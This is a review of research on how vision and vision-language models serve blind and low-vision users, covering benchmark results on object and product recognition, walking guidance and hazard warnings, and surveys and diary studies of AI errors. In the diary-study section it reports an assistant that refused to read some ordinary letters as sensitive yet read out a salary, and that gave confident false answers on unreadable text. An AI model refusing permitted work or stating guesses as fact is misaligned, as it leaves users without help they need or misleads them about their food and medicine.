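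The phrases also came from annotators rather than users. In the labels that ORBIT's contributors typed themselves, colours are more common than materials. More than a dozen everyday objects have a colour in their name, such as "green water bottle" and "my purple mask", but only two have a material in theirs, a styrofoam cup and a brown leather bracelet. Many contributors may have had enough sight to see colours, or have learned them from other people. The result for materials is relevant to people who describe things by touch, but ORBIT's labels don't suggest that most of its contributors name their belongings this way.

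### Models built on CLIP

Massiceti and colleagues also tested three larger systems that contain CLIP. They used 20 ORBIT objects, the five that CLIP had recognized best and the five it had recognized worst from each type. They used nine frames of each object, 180 in all.

OWL-ViT draws a box around an object that the user names and gives the box a confidence score. It found six of the ten everyday objects in all nine frames, but only three of the ten disability objects. Correct boxes had an average score of 0.084 for everyday objects and 0.016 for disability objects, while wrong boxes averaged 0.008 for both types. An app that reported only boxes scoring above 0.03, for example, would leave out most of the wrong boxes, but also many correct boxes around canes and Braille displays.

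CLIPSeg marks the pixels that an object covers. It was about half as confident inside the correct area for disability objects as for everyday ones. In cluttered scenes, it was also about twice as likely to mark something else when the target was a disability object.

DALL-E 2 generates pictures from text, so this test used no photos taken by blind people. The researchers gave it two descriptions of each object and had it make four pictures from each description. It showed the intended object in 74 of the 80 pictures meant to show everyday objects, but in only 18 of the 80 meant to show disability objects. When asked for a guide cane, it produced pictures of walking sticks. For "Victor Reader Stream", a talking book player, it produced pictures of books and rivers.

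DALL-E 2 never produced a valid guide cane, electronic Braille device or liquid level indicator. The ten disability objects included two of each, so all 18 successes must have come from the other four, which were a dog lead, dog waste, a dictaphone and the Victor Reader Stream. Most of those are hardly specific to blind people, so the model's record on specialized equipment is even worse than 18 out of 80. The wording of the prompts may explain the guide cane failures. The prompts used "guide cane" even where the owner had written "white cane", which is the more familiar name, and the researchers did not report trying both.

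These tests show that systems containing CLIP have similar weaknesses. To find out whether the weaknesses come from CLIP, researchers would have to test comparable systems built without it on the same pictures and prompts.

### Retests since then

Karamolegkou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, tested seven vision-language models that accept video on the ORBIT videos. They gave each model a clip and a question, such as what type of accessory appeared in the clip, and had it write an answer without a list of candidates to choose from. Another language model graded each answer on a three-point scale, and the researchers converted the grades into a percentage.

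| Model | Everyday objects (880 clips) | Assistive objects (156 clips) | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL | 69.8% | 39.7% | 30.1 |
| LLaVA-Video | 65.7% | 41.3% | 24.4 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 65.1% | 44.2% | 20.9 |
| InternVL2.5 | 59.1% | 36.5% | 22.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 56.0% | 26.0% | 30.0 |
| VideoChat-Flash | 56.0% | 20.8% | 35.2 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 52.2% | 25.3% | 26.9 |

All seven models did worse on assistive objects than on everyday ones. The average gap was 27 points, about the same as CLIP's on cluttered images. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because the seven models had to answer freely, which is harder than choosing from 20 names as CLIP did, and the grader could give them partial credit. But finding a similar gap with a different method and newer models makes it much less likely that the gap comes from a flaw in the CLIP study, such as its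 misspelled labels. The wording of the questions may even have made assistive objects easier to identify. For Braille readers, the models were asked what kind of assistive device was there, which gives away part of the answer.

The researchers found no sign that any of the models had been trained on ORBIT. That makes ORBIT a fairer test than VizWiz, which was in the training data of at least three of the 12 models they examined overall.

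The researchers also asked the models 294 questions about things that did not appear in the videos. The expected answer was always that there was not enough information, and the models scored between 8% and 18%. Some of these failures may be due to the marking, since "no" is a reasonable answer when someone asks whether there is a cup in the video and there isn't one. When the instructions explicitly allowed the models to reply "Not enough information", all of them improved, but most stayed at or below 50%. The two that improved most also began giving that reply to questions they could have answered.

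All seven models date from 2024 and are small enough to run on a single graphics card, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The assistants that blind people use in late 2026 run on much more capable models, which none of these tests included. None of this work used vision-language models to repeat the comparison between blind users' pictures and web pictures, so the 15-point figure still describes only CLIP as it was in 2023.

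## Tests of vision-language models on household products and street scenes

A blind person who photographs a tin usually knows it's a tin and wants to know whether it contains kidney beans or strawberries. The object tests described so far mostly did not check whether models could identify the contents. In 2026, Garg and colleagues tested how well vision-language models name the exact product in blind people's photos. Other researchers have tested whether such models can guide a blind person through a street or a room, where a wrong answer can cause an injury.

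### Why the captions had to be checked by hand

Garg and colleagues first tried using crowdworkers' captions for the VizWiz photos as the correct answers. But the captions varied in detail, and some named the wrong product, so a model's caption that disagreed with them wasn't necessarily wrong.

The usual automatic scores didn't help either. Most, including CIDEr, compare the wording of a model's caption with captions written by people. "A tin of chicken soup on a kitchen counter" and "a tin of mushroom soup on a kitchen counter" have eight of their nine words in common, so a caption naming the wrong soup would still score well. Scores based on CLIP compare the caption with the picture, but blur in the picture can distort the score. The researchers also decided against having a language model grade the captions, because earlier work had found such graders too lenient about small errors, such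 as Diet Coke for Coke Zero.

They therefore wrote their own answers. They selected VizWiz photos that showed a single packaged product and that at least three of five crowdworkers had been able to caption. They left out books, clothes, banknotes and other things that are hard to identify with certainty. A researcher recorded the product, brand and variety in each photo, for example "candy", "Lemonhead & Friends" and "chewy", and a second researcher checked every entry. Four people spent more than three months on the flawed photos.

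The researchers dropped any photo if they could not settle what it showed. They kept all 729 photos without flaws but only 1,130 of the 1,696 with flaws. The test therefore leaves out a third of the flawed product photos, and models would presumably do badly on many of the missing ones. Accuracy on flawed photos is probably lower in daily use than in the test.

The researchers tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B. At the time, the popular apps Be My AI and Seeing AI ran on GPT-4-class models from OpenAI. Llama and Molmo are open models, so people can run them on their own computers without sending their photos to a company. Each model wrote one caption per photo, 7,436 in total, and the researchers marked each caption right or wrong without knowing which model had written it or which flaws the photo had. To check that they were applying the same standard, all four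 researchers marked the same 200 captions. Their agreement was 0.86, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### Accuracy on clear and flawed photos

| Model | Photos without flaws (729) | Photos with flaws (1,130) | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 74.9% | 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 71.7% | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 44.1% | 42.0 |
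| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 36.1% | 50.7 |

GPT-4.1 was wrong about 11 of the 729 clear photos and 284 of the 1,130 flawed ones, which makes its error rate about 17 times as high on the flawed photos. Blind people took both sets, so the gap doesn't come from comparing their photos with other people's. The models' results on the clear photos also show that they could recognize most of the products.

Most of the flawed photos (59%) had more than one flaw, and accuracy was usually lower on these.

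| Flaws in the photo | Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini | Llama | Molmo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89% | 87% | 71% | 35% |
| Framing only | 250 | 84% | 76% | 56% | 50% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78% | 79% | 50% | 52% |
| Framing and rotation | 146 | 77% | 71% | 47% | 28% |
| Blur and framing | 242 | 71% | 68% | 36% | 36% |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57% | 67% | 36% | 19% |
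| Blur, framing and rotation | 132 | 64% | 65% | 27% | 16% |

(Another 87 photos had other flaws or combinations.)

GPT-4.1 did slightly better on photos with all three flaws than on those with only blur and rotation, but the smaller group had only 75 photos, so the difference is probably due to chance. Molmo named 50% of the products in badly framed photos but only 35% in rotated ones, a gap too large to be due to chance. The other three models did better on rotated photos than on badly framed ones.

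### What an 88% fall in the odds means

To estimate how much each flaw contributes, Garg and colleagues used logistic regression, as Massiceti and colleagues had done for CLIP. For GPT-4.1 and a product with neither a rounded label nor a large panel of text, their equation reduces to:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 3.64 − 2.14*B* − 1.86*F* − 1.58*R* + 1.19*BF* + 0.58*BR* + 1.04*FR* − 0.56*BFR*

Here *p* is the probability of a correct caption, and *B*, *F* and *R* are 1 if the photo is blurred, badly framed or rotated, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The left side is the log-odds, and raising *e* to that power gives the number of correct captions for each wrong one.

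| Flaws | Log-odds | Odds | Predicted accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.64 | 38 to 1 | 97% |
| Blur | 1.50 | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| Blur and framing | 0.83 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| Blur, framing and rotation | 0.30 | 1.4 to 1 | 58% |

Garg and colleagues report that blur reduces the odds of a correct caption by 88%. For GPT-4.1, the odds fall from 38:1 to 4.5:1, which is a drop in accuracy of about 16 percentage points, from 97.4% to 81.7%.

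Llama's odds of a correct answer fall slightly less (by 85%), but its accuracy drops much further, from 87% to 49%, because it starts out less accurate.

The terms with two letters, such as 1.19*BF*, are interactions, which apply only if the photo has both flaws. If the effects of blur and bad framing just added up, the log-odds would be 3.64 − 2.14 − 1.86 = −0.36, which means 41% accuracy. The interaction adds 1.19 back, which raises the prediction to 70%. Two flaws together therefore lower the log-odds by less than the sum of their separate effects. Garg and colleagues think this is because once a photo is bad enough for models to do poorly on it, further flaws make little difference.

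This effect is hard to see in GPT-4.1's accuracy figures. Bad framing lowers its predicted accuracy by about 12 points whether the photo is sharp (97% to 86%) or blurred (82% to 70%). The explanation fits Llama better, since the drop is 34 points on a sharp photo and 14 on a blurred one. The choice of photos may also have contributed to the positive interactions. Photos with several severe flaws would rarely have been included in the test, because nobody could have identified the product.

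Like the CLIP regression, this one treats related observations as independent. Each photo has captions from four models, and counting them as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. The regression also records each photo flaw only as present or absent, so it doesn't distinguish slight blur from severe blur.

Large panels of text, such as nutrition tables, reduced the odds of a correct caption by 44%, while rounded labels made no measurable difference. The result for rounded labels seems to conflict with blind people's complaints about tins and bottles, but the main difficulty with a tin may be getting the right side to face the camera. The test can't measure this, because it includes only photos that show enough of the product to identify it.

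### Incomplete captions and wrong products

A caption counted as correct only if it had the product, brand and variety right, apart from small spelling mistakes and differences in wording. Llama's caption for a blurred box of Chewy Lemonhead & Friends candy counted as wrong because it left out "chewy" and "& Friends". Only GPT-4.1 identified a blurred tin of light red kidney beans. Gemini described sliced strawberries in syrup, Llama tomato soup and Molmo turkey chili. The error rate counts an incomplete product name the same as the wrong food, so GPT-4.1's 25% error rate on flawed photos does not measure how often it would mislead someone about what they are holding.

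*VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade answers given to blind users, uses a finer grading scheme with 11 types of failure. These include omitting important visible details, misreading text, and giving a definite answer when the picture is blurry or ambiguous. Regrading GPT-4.1's 284 wrong captions this way would show how many were dangerous rather than merely incomplete.

The models sometimes filled in parts of a product's name that the photo didn't show, and this led to some of the wrong captions. In one photo of a bag of Tide Pods, only "Tid" and "DS" were visible, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini both completed the name correctly. In a photo of a 12-pack of Sprite Zero, the word "Zero" was visible but the brand was not. GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper Zero and the other three models called it Pepsi Zero.

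Very small differences between photos can affect whether models identify a product. Two photos show the same box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, blurred and turned by 90 degrees. In one, half of the "M" is outside the frame, and all four models failed to identify the box. In the other, the whole "M" is visible, and three of the four identified it correctly. This is only one pair, but the product and the other flaws are the same in both photos, so the effect of the missing half letter is unusually clear.

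### Limits of the product test

Every photo shows a single product, whereas a kitchen shelf holds dozens. Most of the brands are American, and there are too few British ones to analyse separately. Garg and colleagues expect the models to do worse on products from non-English-speaking countries. They also could not reliably check expiry dates or ingredient lists, although blind people want to know both.

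The photos come from a public dataset and are more than ten years old. The models may have been trained on some of them, perhaps together with the crowdworkers' captions, which could have raised their scores. This could have affected both clear and flawed photos, so it's hard to say whether it made the gap look larger or smaller. Old packaging could have lowered scores if a product looks different today.

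All four models received the same prompt, which discouraged vague language. Discouraging vagueness is reasonable if a caption is meant to be useful, but it may also have encouraged guessing. Another prompt might have produced fewer wrong brands and more captions describing the label as unreadable, though the marking scheme would still have counted those captions as errors.

The models also had only one attempt. A blind person who gets a strange answer can take another photo, turn the tin or ask another question. The scores measure performance on the first photo, which is little guide to how often people eventually find out what they have. But repeated attempts take time, and someone who is told that their beans are strawberries in syrup may not know that they need a second photo.

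### Newer models and unclear pictures

Newer models have replaced all four. Nobody seems to have published the newer models' scores on these 1,859 photos, so it is unknown how much of the 24-point gap remains. Results from late 2026 address parts of this question.

*Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) compared 14 models with four people who had normal vision. They had to name the object in greyscale photos with increasing amounts of blur, choosing from 16 kinds of object. Blur lowered every model's accuracy. Seven models, including the three leading commercial ones in the study, lost as much accuracy as people did, and none of the 14 tolerated more blur than people. The best models therefore seem to handle blur about as well as sighted people on this task. The result may not carry over to blind people's photos of products, because telling a car from a dog is much easier than reading the flavour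 on a packet, and the study used ordinary photos with blur added on purpose.

A model that can't make out the label could still say so. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) looked at questions that a model answered correctly when given a photo cut into tiles but not when given the whole photo, most likely because the whole photo had lost a small detail. On these questions, Claude and Gemini models both said about half the time that they couldn't tell, but their other answers differed.

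| Model | Said it could not tell | Wrong with high confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku | 53% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 52% | 48% |
| Gemini Flash | 57% | 43% |

"High confidence" means a self-reported confidence score of 70 or more. The questions were multiple-choice, so a plausible guess was always available. When the Gemini models were given printed codes too small to read, their responses indicated that the codes had been read or gave high confidence at most 14% of the time. Misplaced confidence therefore depends on how the question is asked as well as on the model. An app that prompts a model to describe a product freely might produce results that differ from those of both tests.

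A correct answer is more trustworthy if the model got it from the right part of the photo. Azim, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People*, tested this on VizWiz photos with two small open models. In a preliminary check, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered about 60% of the questions correctly and Gemma3-4B about 38%. The team then divided each photo into segments, hid different combinations of them, and recorded how much the model's answer changed. The segments that mattered most should match the area that people had marked as containing the answer. To measure the match, they divided the area that the two regions share by the total area they cover:

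IoU = |*P* ∩ *G*| / |*P* ∪ *G*|

*P* is the model's region and *G* is the one that people marked. A perfect match scores 1. The best results were 0.45 for Gemma and 0.43 for Qwen, but Gemma's score ranged from 0.30 to 0.45 depending on which program divided the photo into segments. Azim and colleagues accept that they can't attribute the low scores to the models often relying on the wrong part of the picture, because the segments may have been a poor fit.

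### Directions for walking

Unlike captioning products, guiding people involves distances and directions. In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, Kim, An and colleagues (2025) tested models' guidance on 1,152 street and indoor scenes. They chose clear pictures with at least five recognizable objects because they consider the quality of VizWiz photos too poor to represent modern cameras. GPT-4o mini wrote requests that a blind person might make, such as for help entering a particular shop. Sighted annotators removed unsuitable requests and added some of their own, leaving 4,979.

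Eight blind and low-vision people, seven men and one other participant, most aged around 50, judged descriptions written by several models. The descriptions generally made them less afraid of moving around. The participants wanted a short overview first, then the obstacles and the steps to take, with directions and distances instead of general warnings to watch out for cars. They also preferred versions that a person had corrected, though they didn't know which ones those were.

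The participants rated the texts without walking anywhere, so they could judge whether a description sounded useful but not whether it would have got them to the door. Kim and colleagues relied on 25 sighted raters to judge accuracy. Two or three of them scored each of the 2,112 answers, which three open models had written and GPT-4o mini had polished.

The raters often found mistakes in directions and distances. They also marked nearly 1,000 answers as containing hallucinations, which here include irrelevant details, repetition and steps in the wrong order. Yet they rated most answers as entirely safe and actionable. An instruction to walk five steps and turn left can be safe to follow and still take someone to the wrong place. Even an answer that the paper presents as a good example tells a user who wants to enter a building on the left to "turn right in the 10 o'clock direction", although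 ten o'clock is to the left.

The models made these mistakes on clear pictures, so a blind pedestrian can get bad directions even from a good photo. Blur and bad framing cause further errors. However, the models were small or inexpensive ones from 2023 and 2024, so the error rates are a poor guide to current assistants.

The study also supports the decision by Garg and colleagues to check captions by hand. Kim and colleagues compared their blind and low-vision participants' ratings with several automatic scores, using a rank correlation where 100 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A common score based on CLIP had a correlation of 52 with people's ratings in a general caption dataset, but −2 with these participants' ratings. The best existing score reached only 10. Although the ratings come from few people, a score that barely tracks their preferences is not a sound basis for choosing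 a model for them.

### Warnings on video

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built *VIABench* to test whether models give warnings without being asked, because someone walking with a phone or camera glasses can't ask about a step they don't know is there. They collected 530 videos that visually impaired people had posted online, about 44 hours in total, and filmed another 231 in which annotators imitated the way blind people move a camera. Annotators marked when a warning was due and what it should say. In two further tasks, models answered questions about the scene and guided a user step by step, for example towards an object.

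| Model | Warnings | Questions | Step-by-step guidance | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 21.9 | 62.9 | 51.7 | 28.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.3 | 58.8 | 43.5 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 56.6 | 43.5 | 25.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B (best open model) | 18.5 | 39.5 | 20.1 | 19.1 |

The overall score is close to the warning score, so warnings evidently dominate it. A plain average of the three tasks would give GPT-5 about 45. The warning score combines how many of the marked events a model warned about in time with how accurate its warnings were, so 21.9 doesn't mean that GPT-5 caught 22% of the hazards. It is still low for something a pedestrian might rely on. GPT-5 scored 18.9 for obstacles alone and 8.7 for pedestrian traffic lights, compared with 28.7 for Gemini.

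GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o by about 3 points on warnings, 6 on questions and 8 on guidance. These modest gains are uncertain, because GPT-5 also graded the answers to questions and the guidance, and may have rated its own output too highly. The three models designed to comment on live video did worst, and the best of them scored 3.1 on warnings. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to training on narrow material such as automatic narrations.

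Liu and colleagues attribute some of the failures to poor footage, but some of the models' instructions assumed that the user could see. When a user asked for help finding an object, a model might reply "pick it up" without giving its location.

People who post videos of their daily lives have probably had more practice with a camera than most blind people, and Liu and colleagues selected the videos partly for quality. Even so, the footage included covered lenses, bad exposure and cameras held upside down, and the test checked whether models alerted the user to such problems. GPT-5 scored 25.7 on warnings about a covered camera, and Gemini scored 27.1. On other abnormal pictures, they scored 42.9 and 63.6. A missed warning is especially risky while walking, because the user can't tell whether the assistant has found no obstacles or can no longer see the pavement.

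## What blind users report, and which errors they can catch

A benchmark counts a wrong caption the same whether the reader would spot the mistake at once or take the wrong medicine because of it. To find out which errors people notice and which they act on, researchers have to ask blind and low-vision people or watch them use the apps.

Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 people in March 2025, before testing models on household products. They recruited through email lists, including those of two national organisations for blind people. They accepted only current AI users, which excluded people who had tried AI apps and given up. At least 80% had a university degree. Most used Be My AI (77%) and Seeing AI (70%), and 38% used ChatGPT and 29% used Ray-Ban Meta camera glasses.

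### Which jobs people give to AI

| Task | Would usually use only AI |
| --- | --- |
| Reading a food label | 69% |
| Identifying toiletries | 67% |
| Identifying an unknown item at home | 64% |
| Reading a medicine label | 45% |
| Checking for allergens | 37% |
| Comparing two products | 31% |
| Checking an expiry date | 27% |

The figure for medicine is surprisingly high, since several apps warn against this use and 53% of respondents leaned towards human help when safety mattered most. Privacy may be part of the reason, as 56% preferred AI when privacy mattered most, often because they found it embarrassing to discuss personal matters with a stranger. A medicine label involves both safety and privacy, so people have to decide which matters more.

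In shops, about half preferred a human helper. One respondent explained that a person can often guess where to look, which makes the search faster.

### Getting a usable photo

Two thirds of those who answered the question (49 people) said taking a good photo was the hardest part of getting a caption. Most respondents (63%) needed two or three photos, and 23% needed only one. Nearly half typically spent two to four minutes getting the information they wanted, and another fifth spent five to nine. That can be longer than VizWiz users once waited for a human answer. Some respondents had physical disabilities that made it hard to hold the camera steady.

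Garg and colleagues asked how much each problem affects captions and how well the apps help people detect it. Both questions used a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (to a great extent).

| Problem | Effect on captions | Help from the app |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Framing | 3.54 | 2.75 |
| Blur | 3.50 | 2.74 |
| Distance from the object | 3.45 | 2.22 |
| Position of the hand | 3.35 | 2.12 |
| Lighting | 3.15 | 2.35 |
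| Rotation | 3.13 | 2.58 |

The apps help least with hand position and distance, although respondents thought both mattered more than lighting or rotation. Their view of rotation fits the product test, in which GPT-4.1 did better with rotated photos than with blurred or badly framed ones. But people can only attribute errors to problems they know about, and 15 respondents weren't sure whether rotation made a difference.

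Seeing AI beeps to help users bring an object or barcode into view. Fourteen people commented positively on this feature, and 27 were negative or had mixed feelings. Some said the beeps could mislead them into fitting the whole object into the picture when they needed only a small part of it. Be My AI comments on a photo after the user has taken it, and 26 of 47 people liked this feedback. Others complained it didn't help them correct the problem. "You have to tell someone how to fix it," wrote one respondent, who pointed out that many users have been blind since birth and have no experience of photography. Only six of the 86 respondents felt very or extremely confident that they would know why a photo wasn't good enough.

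### Errors that people noticed

Respondents rated how often they encountered different kinds of error, from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). Captions that left out critical information scored highest, at 3.82. Partly correct captions scored 3.32, inaccurate ones 3.24 and completely invented ones 2.66.

This order may partly reflect which errors are easy to notice. Someone who wants to know what kind of beans they have and hears only "beans" knows the answer is incomplete, but if the app makes up a kind, the answer gives no sign that it is wrong. Touch can expose some wrong answers. One respondent's app identified green beans as spark plugs, and another's identified a pair of boots as food. Errors are much harder to catch when an app confuses garlic powder with turmeric, or frozen shrimp with frozen chicken.

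An app identified one respondent's tinned pears as peaches, to which the respondent's husband is very allergic. That mistake would only have kept him from eating harmless pears, but the reverse could make him seriously ill, and the two tins may feel the same. Another respondent became suspicious only when a prescription was taking far too long to finish, and then rang the pharmacy.

The survey includes only errors that people noticed, and more than half of the respondents said they rarely or never check product captions with a sighted person. Errors could therefore occur much more often than respondents report them.

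### Why the same error can cost a blind user more

Hong, Gandhi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Blind Users Accessing Their Training Images in Teachable Object Recognizers* that inspecting recognition errors usually requires sight, the ability the technology is meant to replace. If an app gives an odd answer about a tin, a sighted person can check the label, but a blind person has to take more photos, try another app or ask someone.

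Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analysed a larger survey, in which the American Foundation for the Blind collected answers in 2025 from 622 people who use AI to describe pictures or read text. Of the 290 blind and low-vision users, 61 (21%) said that an AI mistake had hurt them, compared with about 9% of sighted users, whether or not they had other disabilities.

Part of the difference may come from how much people use the tools. About half of the blind and low-vision users relied on AI descriptions every day, compared with 9% of sighted users, so they had many more chances to encounter a harmful error. They may also use the tools for riskier tasks. The survey therefore shows that more blind users are harmed, but not how much more harmful each error is to them.

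A slightly larger share of disabled users than non-disabled users called the descriptions "mostly accurate" (59% compared with 52%). Disabled users may overlook more errors, or they may have become better at getting good answers through practice.

One person in the survey asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of skin medicine and heard "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The mistake was obvious because ointment doesn't come as tablets. If the tool had said to apply it four times a day instead of twice, the user would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

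The survey found a similar pattern among deaf and hard-of-hearing people who use automatic captions for speech, 24% of whom said a caption error had affected them negatively, compared with 4% of non-disabled users. These errors don't involve image datasets, but they also affect people who can't easily check the output against the original.

### An experiment on catching mistakes

Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, measured how many of a recognition app's mistakes people catch. They sent equipment, including a phone with the app and 15 grocery products, to the homes of 12 blind and low-vision people. Some of the products were hard to tell apart by touch, such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke. They had trained the app on 3,375 photos of these products, all taken by blind people in an earlier study.

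Participants first heard a list of the products. They then picked one at random, photographed it and listened to the app's answer. If the app said "Don't know", they took another photo. Once it named a product, they said whether they thought the name was right and how certain they were. Each person went through all 15 products twice.

| App's answer | Participant's judgement | Average trials per person | Certain or very certain |
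| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 21.8 | 90% |
| Right | Wrong | 0.8 | 40% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3.2 | 76% |
| Wrong | Right | 3.7 | 84% |

(The averages add up to 29.5 of the 30 trials.)

Participants caught 49% of the mistakes on average, though some caught far more than others. When they accepted an answer, they felt certain about it almost as often when it was wrong (84%) as when it was right (90%).

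Participants' checking helped. About 23% of the app's answers were wrong, compared with 14% of the answers that participants accepted and would have acted on (3.7 out of 25.5). Sighted people reading the packets would have caught nearly all of these mistakes, so the same app would have served a sighted person much better.

Participants didn't get better with practice. They caught 51% of the mistakes in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They took about seven seconds to decide in the first round and four in the second. Even so, eight of the 12 said that finding the mistakes had not been difficult.

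"Don't know" was more useful to participants than a wrong product name. In more than half of the 216 cases where the app returned "don't know", they turned the product to show a different side. A wrong name gave them no reason to try again unless they already doubted it.

The experiment may overstate how many mistakes people catch in daily life, because participants were looking for them and knew all the possible products. One participant noticed a mistake only because the app identified two cans of sparkling water as apricot, and the participant knew that only one could be. The experiment may also understate how many people catch, because the researchers deliberately chose similar products, and people at home often remember what they bought and where they put it. The app gave only a product name, whereas newer assistants write whole paragraphs, which may contain more clues and more mistakes.

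### How people check

Hong and Kacorri also asked the 12 participants about the apps they already used. In nine of the 20 cases they described of using a particular app, they never checked its answers. "If it's wrong, I wouldn't know," said one user of Seeing AI. Others relied on context. For example, a garbled sentence suggests that the app has misread some text, and an app that identifies a packet as diced tomatoes is probably wrong if the contents slosh like a liquid.

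Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, studied another habit, putting the same picture through several apps and comparing the answers. They automated this by having GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each describe every picture three times. Fifteen blind people, some with light perception, looked for unreliable claims about nine difficult pictures. For some pictures they got one description, for others a list of all nine descriptions, and for the rest a combined text marking where the models' descriptions differed.

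| | One description | List of nine | Combined text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims reported as unreliable, per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False claims correctly identified, in total | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Rated reliability (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Chen and colleagues describe the increase from 0.53 to 2.62 as a 4.9-fold improvement in people's ability to identify unreliable claims. But nine descriptions probably contain more false claims than one, so participants had more to find. The study counts the claims they reported but doesn't show what share of the false ones they caught. Participants weren't just becoming suspicious of everything, because among the reported claims that the researchers could classify as reliable or not, they were right in 88% of cases with the combined text and 78% with a single description.

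When people had only one description, they most often doubted a claim because it lacked detail. This is a poor test, since a model can invent a detailed answer. When they had several descriptions, they nearly always relied on disagreements between them. But comparing models can't expose a mistake they all make, and three of the four models in the product test mistook Sprite Zero for Pepsi Zero.

### Two weeks of everyday use

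*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) is a diary study of 20 blind and low-vision people who each used an AI assistant in their daily lives for two weeks between October and December 2024. The researchers built the app using GPT-4o and based its design on Seeing AI. It described each photo in one sentence and then answered questions about it. The participants made 551 diary entries.

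About 92% of the app's first descriptions had no false details, but a one-sentence description contains few details that could be wrong. The app did worse when people asked for the details they needed. The researchers judged that 549 of the questions could be answered from the photo.

| Response | Questions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% |
| Incomplete, but nothing false | 35 | 6.4% |
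| Partly false | 43 | 7.8% |
| Entirely false | 79 | 14.4% |
| Declined to answer | 59 | 10.8% |
| Ignored the question or failed technically | 22 | 4.0% |

Overall, 22% of the questions got an answer that contained something false. Questions about text were the most common and had the worst results. The app answered 118 of them, and 54 of those answers (46%) contained something false. Many of the errors, such as a wrong cooking time or a dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg, were hard to notice.

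Participants still gave the app an average of 3.76 out of 5 for trust and 4.13 for satisfaction. Only 26 of the 446 completed entries had one of the two lowest trust ratings, typically because the person had found out about a mistake by acting on the answer or asking someone sighted. One man asked whether his cheese had blue mould on it. The app reported no visible mould, but a friend could see some. Without the friend, he might well have rated that answer as trustworthy.

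The app often declined to answer for the wrong reasons. It refused to read some letters and labels because their contents seemed sensitive, but read out another participant's salary details in full. When text was unreadable, it gave confident-sounding answers instead of declining, much like the models that Karamolegkou and colleagues tested on ORBIT videos.

The newer technology improved satisfaction, which had averaged only 2.76 out of 5 in *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications*, the team's earlier diary study with an older captioning model. But all 20 participants in the new study were experienced users, and the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on the app alone. The results therefore provide little evidence about beginners or people who rely on the app alone for information about their medicine.

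### Evidence on the commercial apps

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues built their own app because researchers cannot collect usage data from commercial ones such as Be My AI. Their 22% error rate therefore applies to GPT-4o with their instructions in late 2024. Be My AI and Seeing AI may do better or worse, depending on their current models and instructions.

Research papers and news coverage don't seem to include any error rates from the makers of Be My AI, Seeing AI or Ray-Ban Meta glasses, though the companies may have published some elsewhere. Outsiders have tested a few products. In one study, cited by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, Seeing AI and the wearable reading device OrCam read every word correctly in printed material such as magazines, but only 13% of words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. The study predates current assistants, so its figures may be out of date, but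 they show that an app's accuracy on a flat page can be a poor guide to its accuracy on a pill bottle.

More recent reports describe problems without measuring how often they occur. Mirchandani's *AI can describe a picture* (2026) describes a University of Maryland study that found Be My AI often gives blind users long answers instead of the specific detail they need. The December news item *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026) summarises a review in *Biomedical Engineering Letters*. According to the review, major commercial systems don't interrupt other output to warn of hazards or indicate how reliable each answer is.

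## Tests of models that detect, describe or generate disabled people

The tests described so far concern disabled people who take pictures or ask about them. Disabled people also appear in pictures that others take or that computers generate. A self-driving car has to detect them, an AI assistant may describe them to someone else, and an image generator (a model that produces a picture from a written prompt) may be asked to depict them. Most of the evidence on these systems concerns wheelchair users, with less on blind and deaf people and very little on disabilities that don't show in a photo.

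### Detecting people with mobility aids

In Jutta Treviranus's simulation of self-driving cars, models ran over a person who was pushing their wheelchair backwards. Adding wheelchair users to the training data didn't help, and the models became more confident. Treviranus suspected that such movement was still too rare in the data, which could also explain the added confidence. Someone who pushes backwards faces away from where they are going. If nearly all the added examples showed people rolling forwards, a model would learn even more firmly that wheelchair users move the way they face. It might then predict that a person entering the road backwards was leaving it. Kamikubo and colleagues, who retell the story, don't say how many models or added examples there were, and they mention no follow-up with people moving backwards. The simulation shows that adding pictures of a group can fail,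 but not how often it does.

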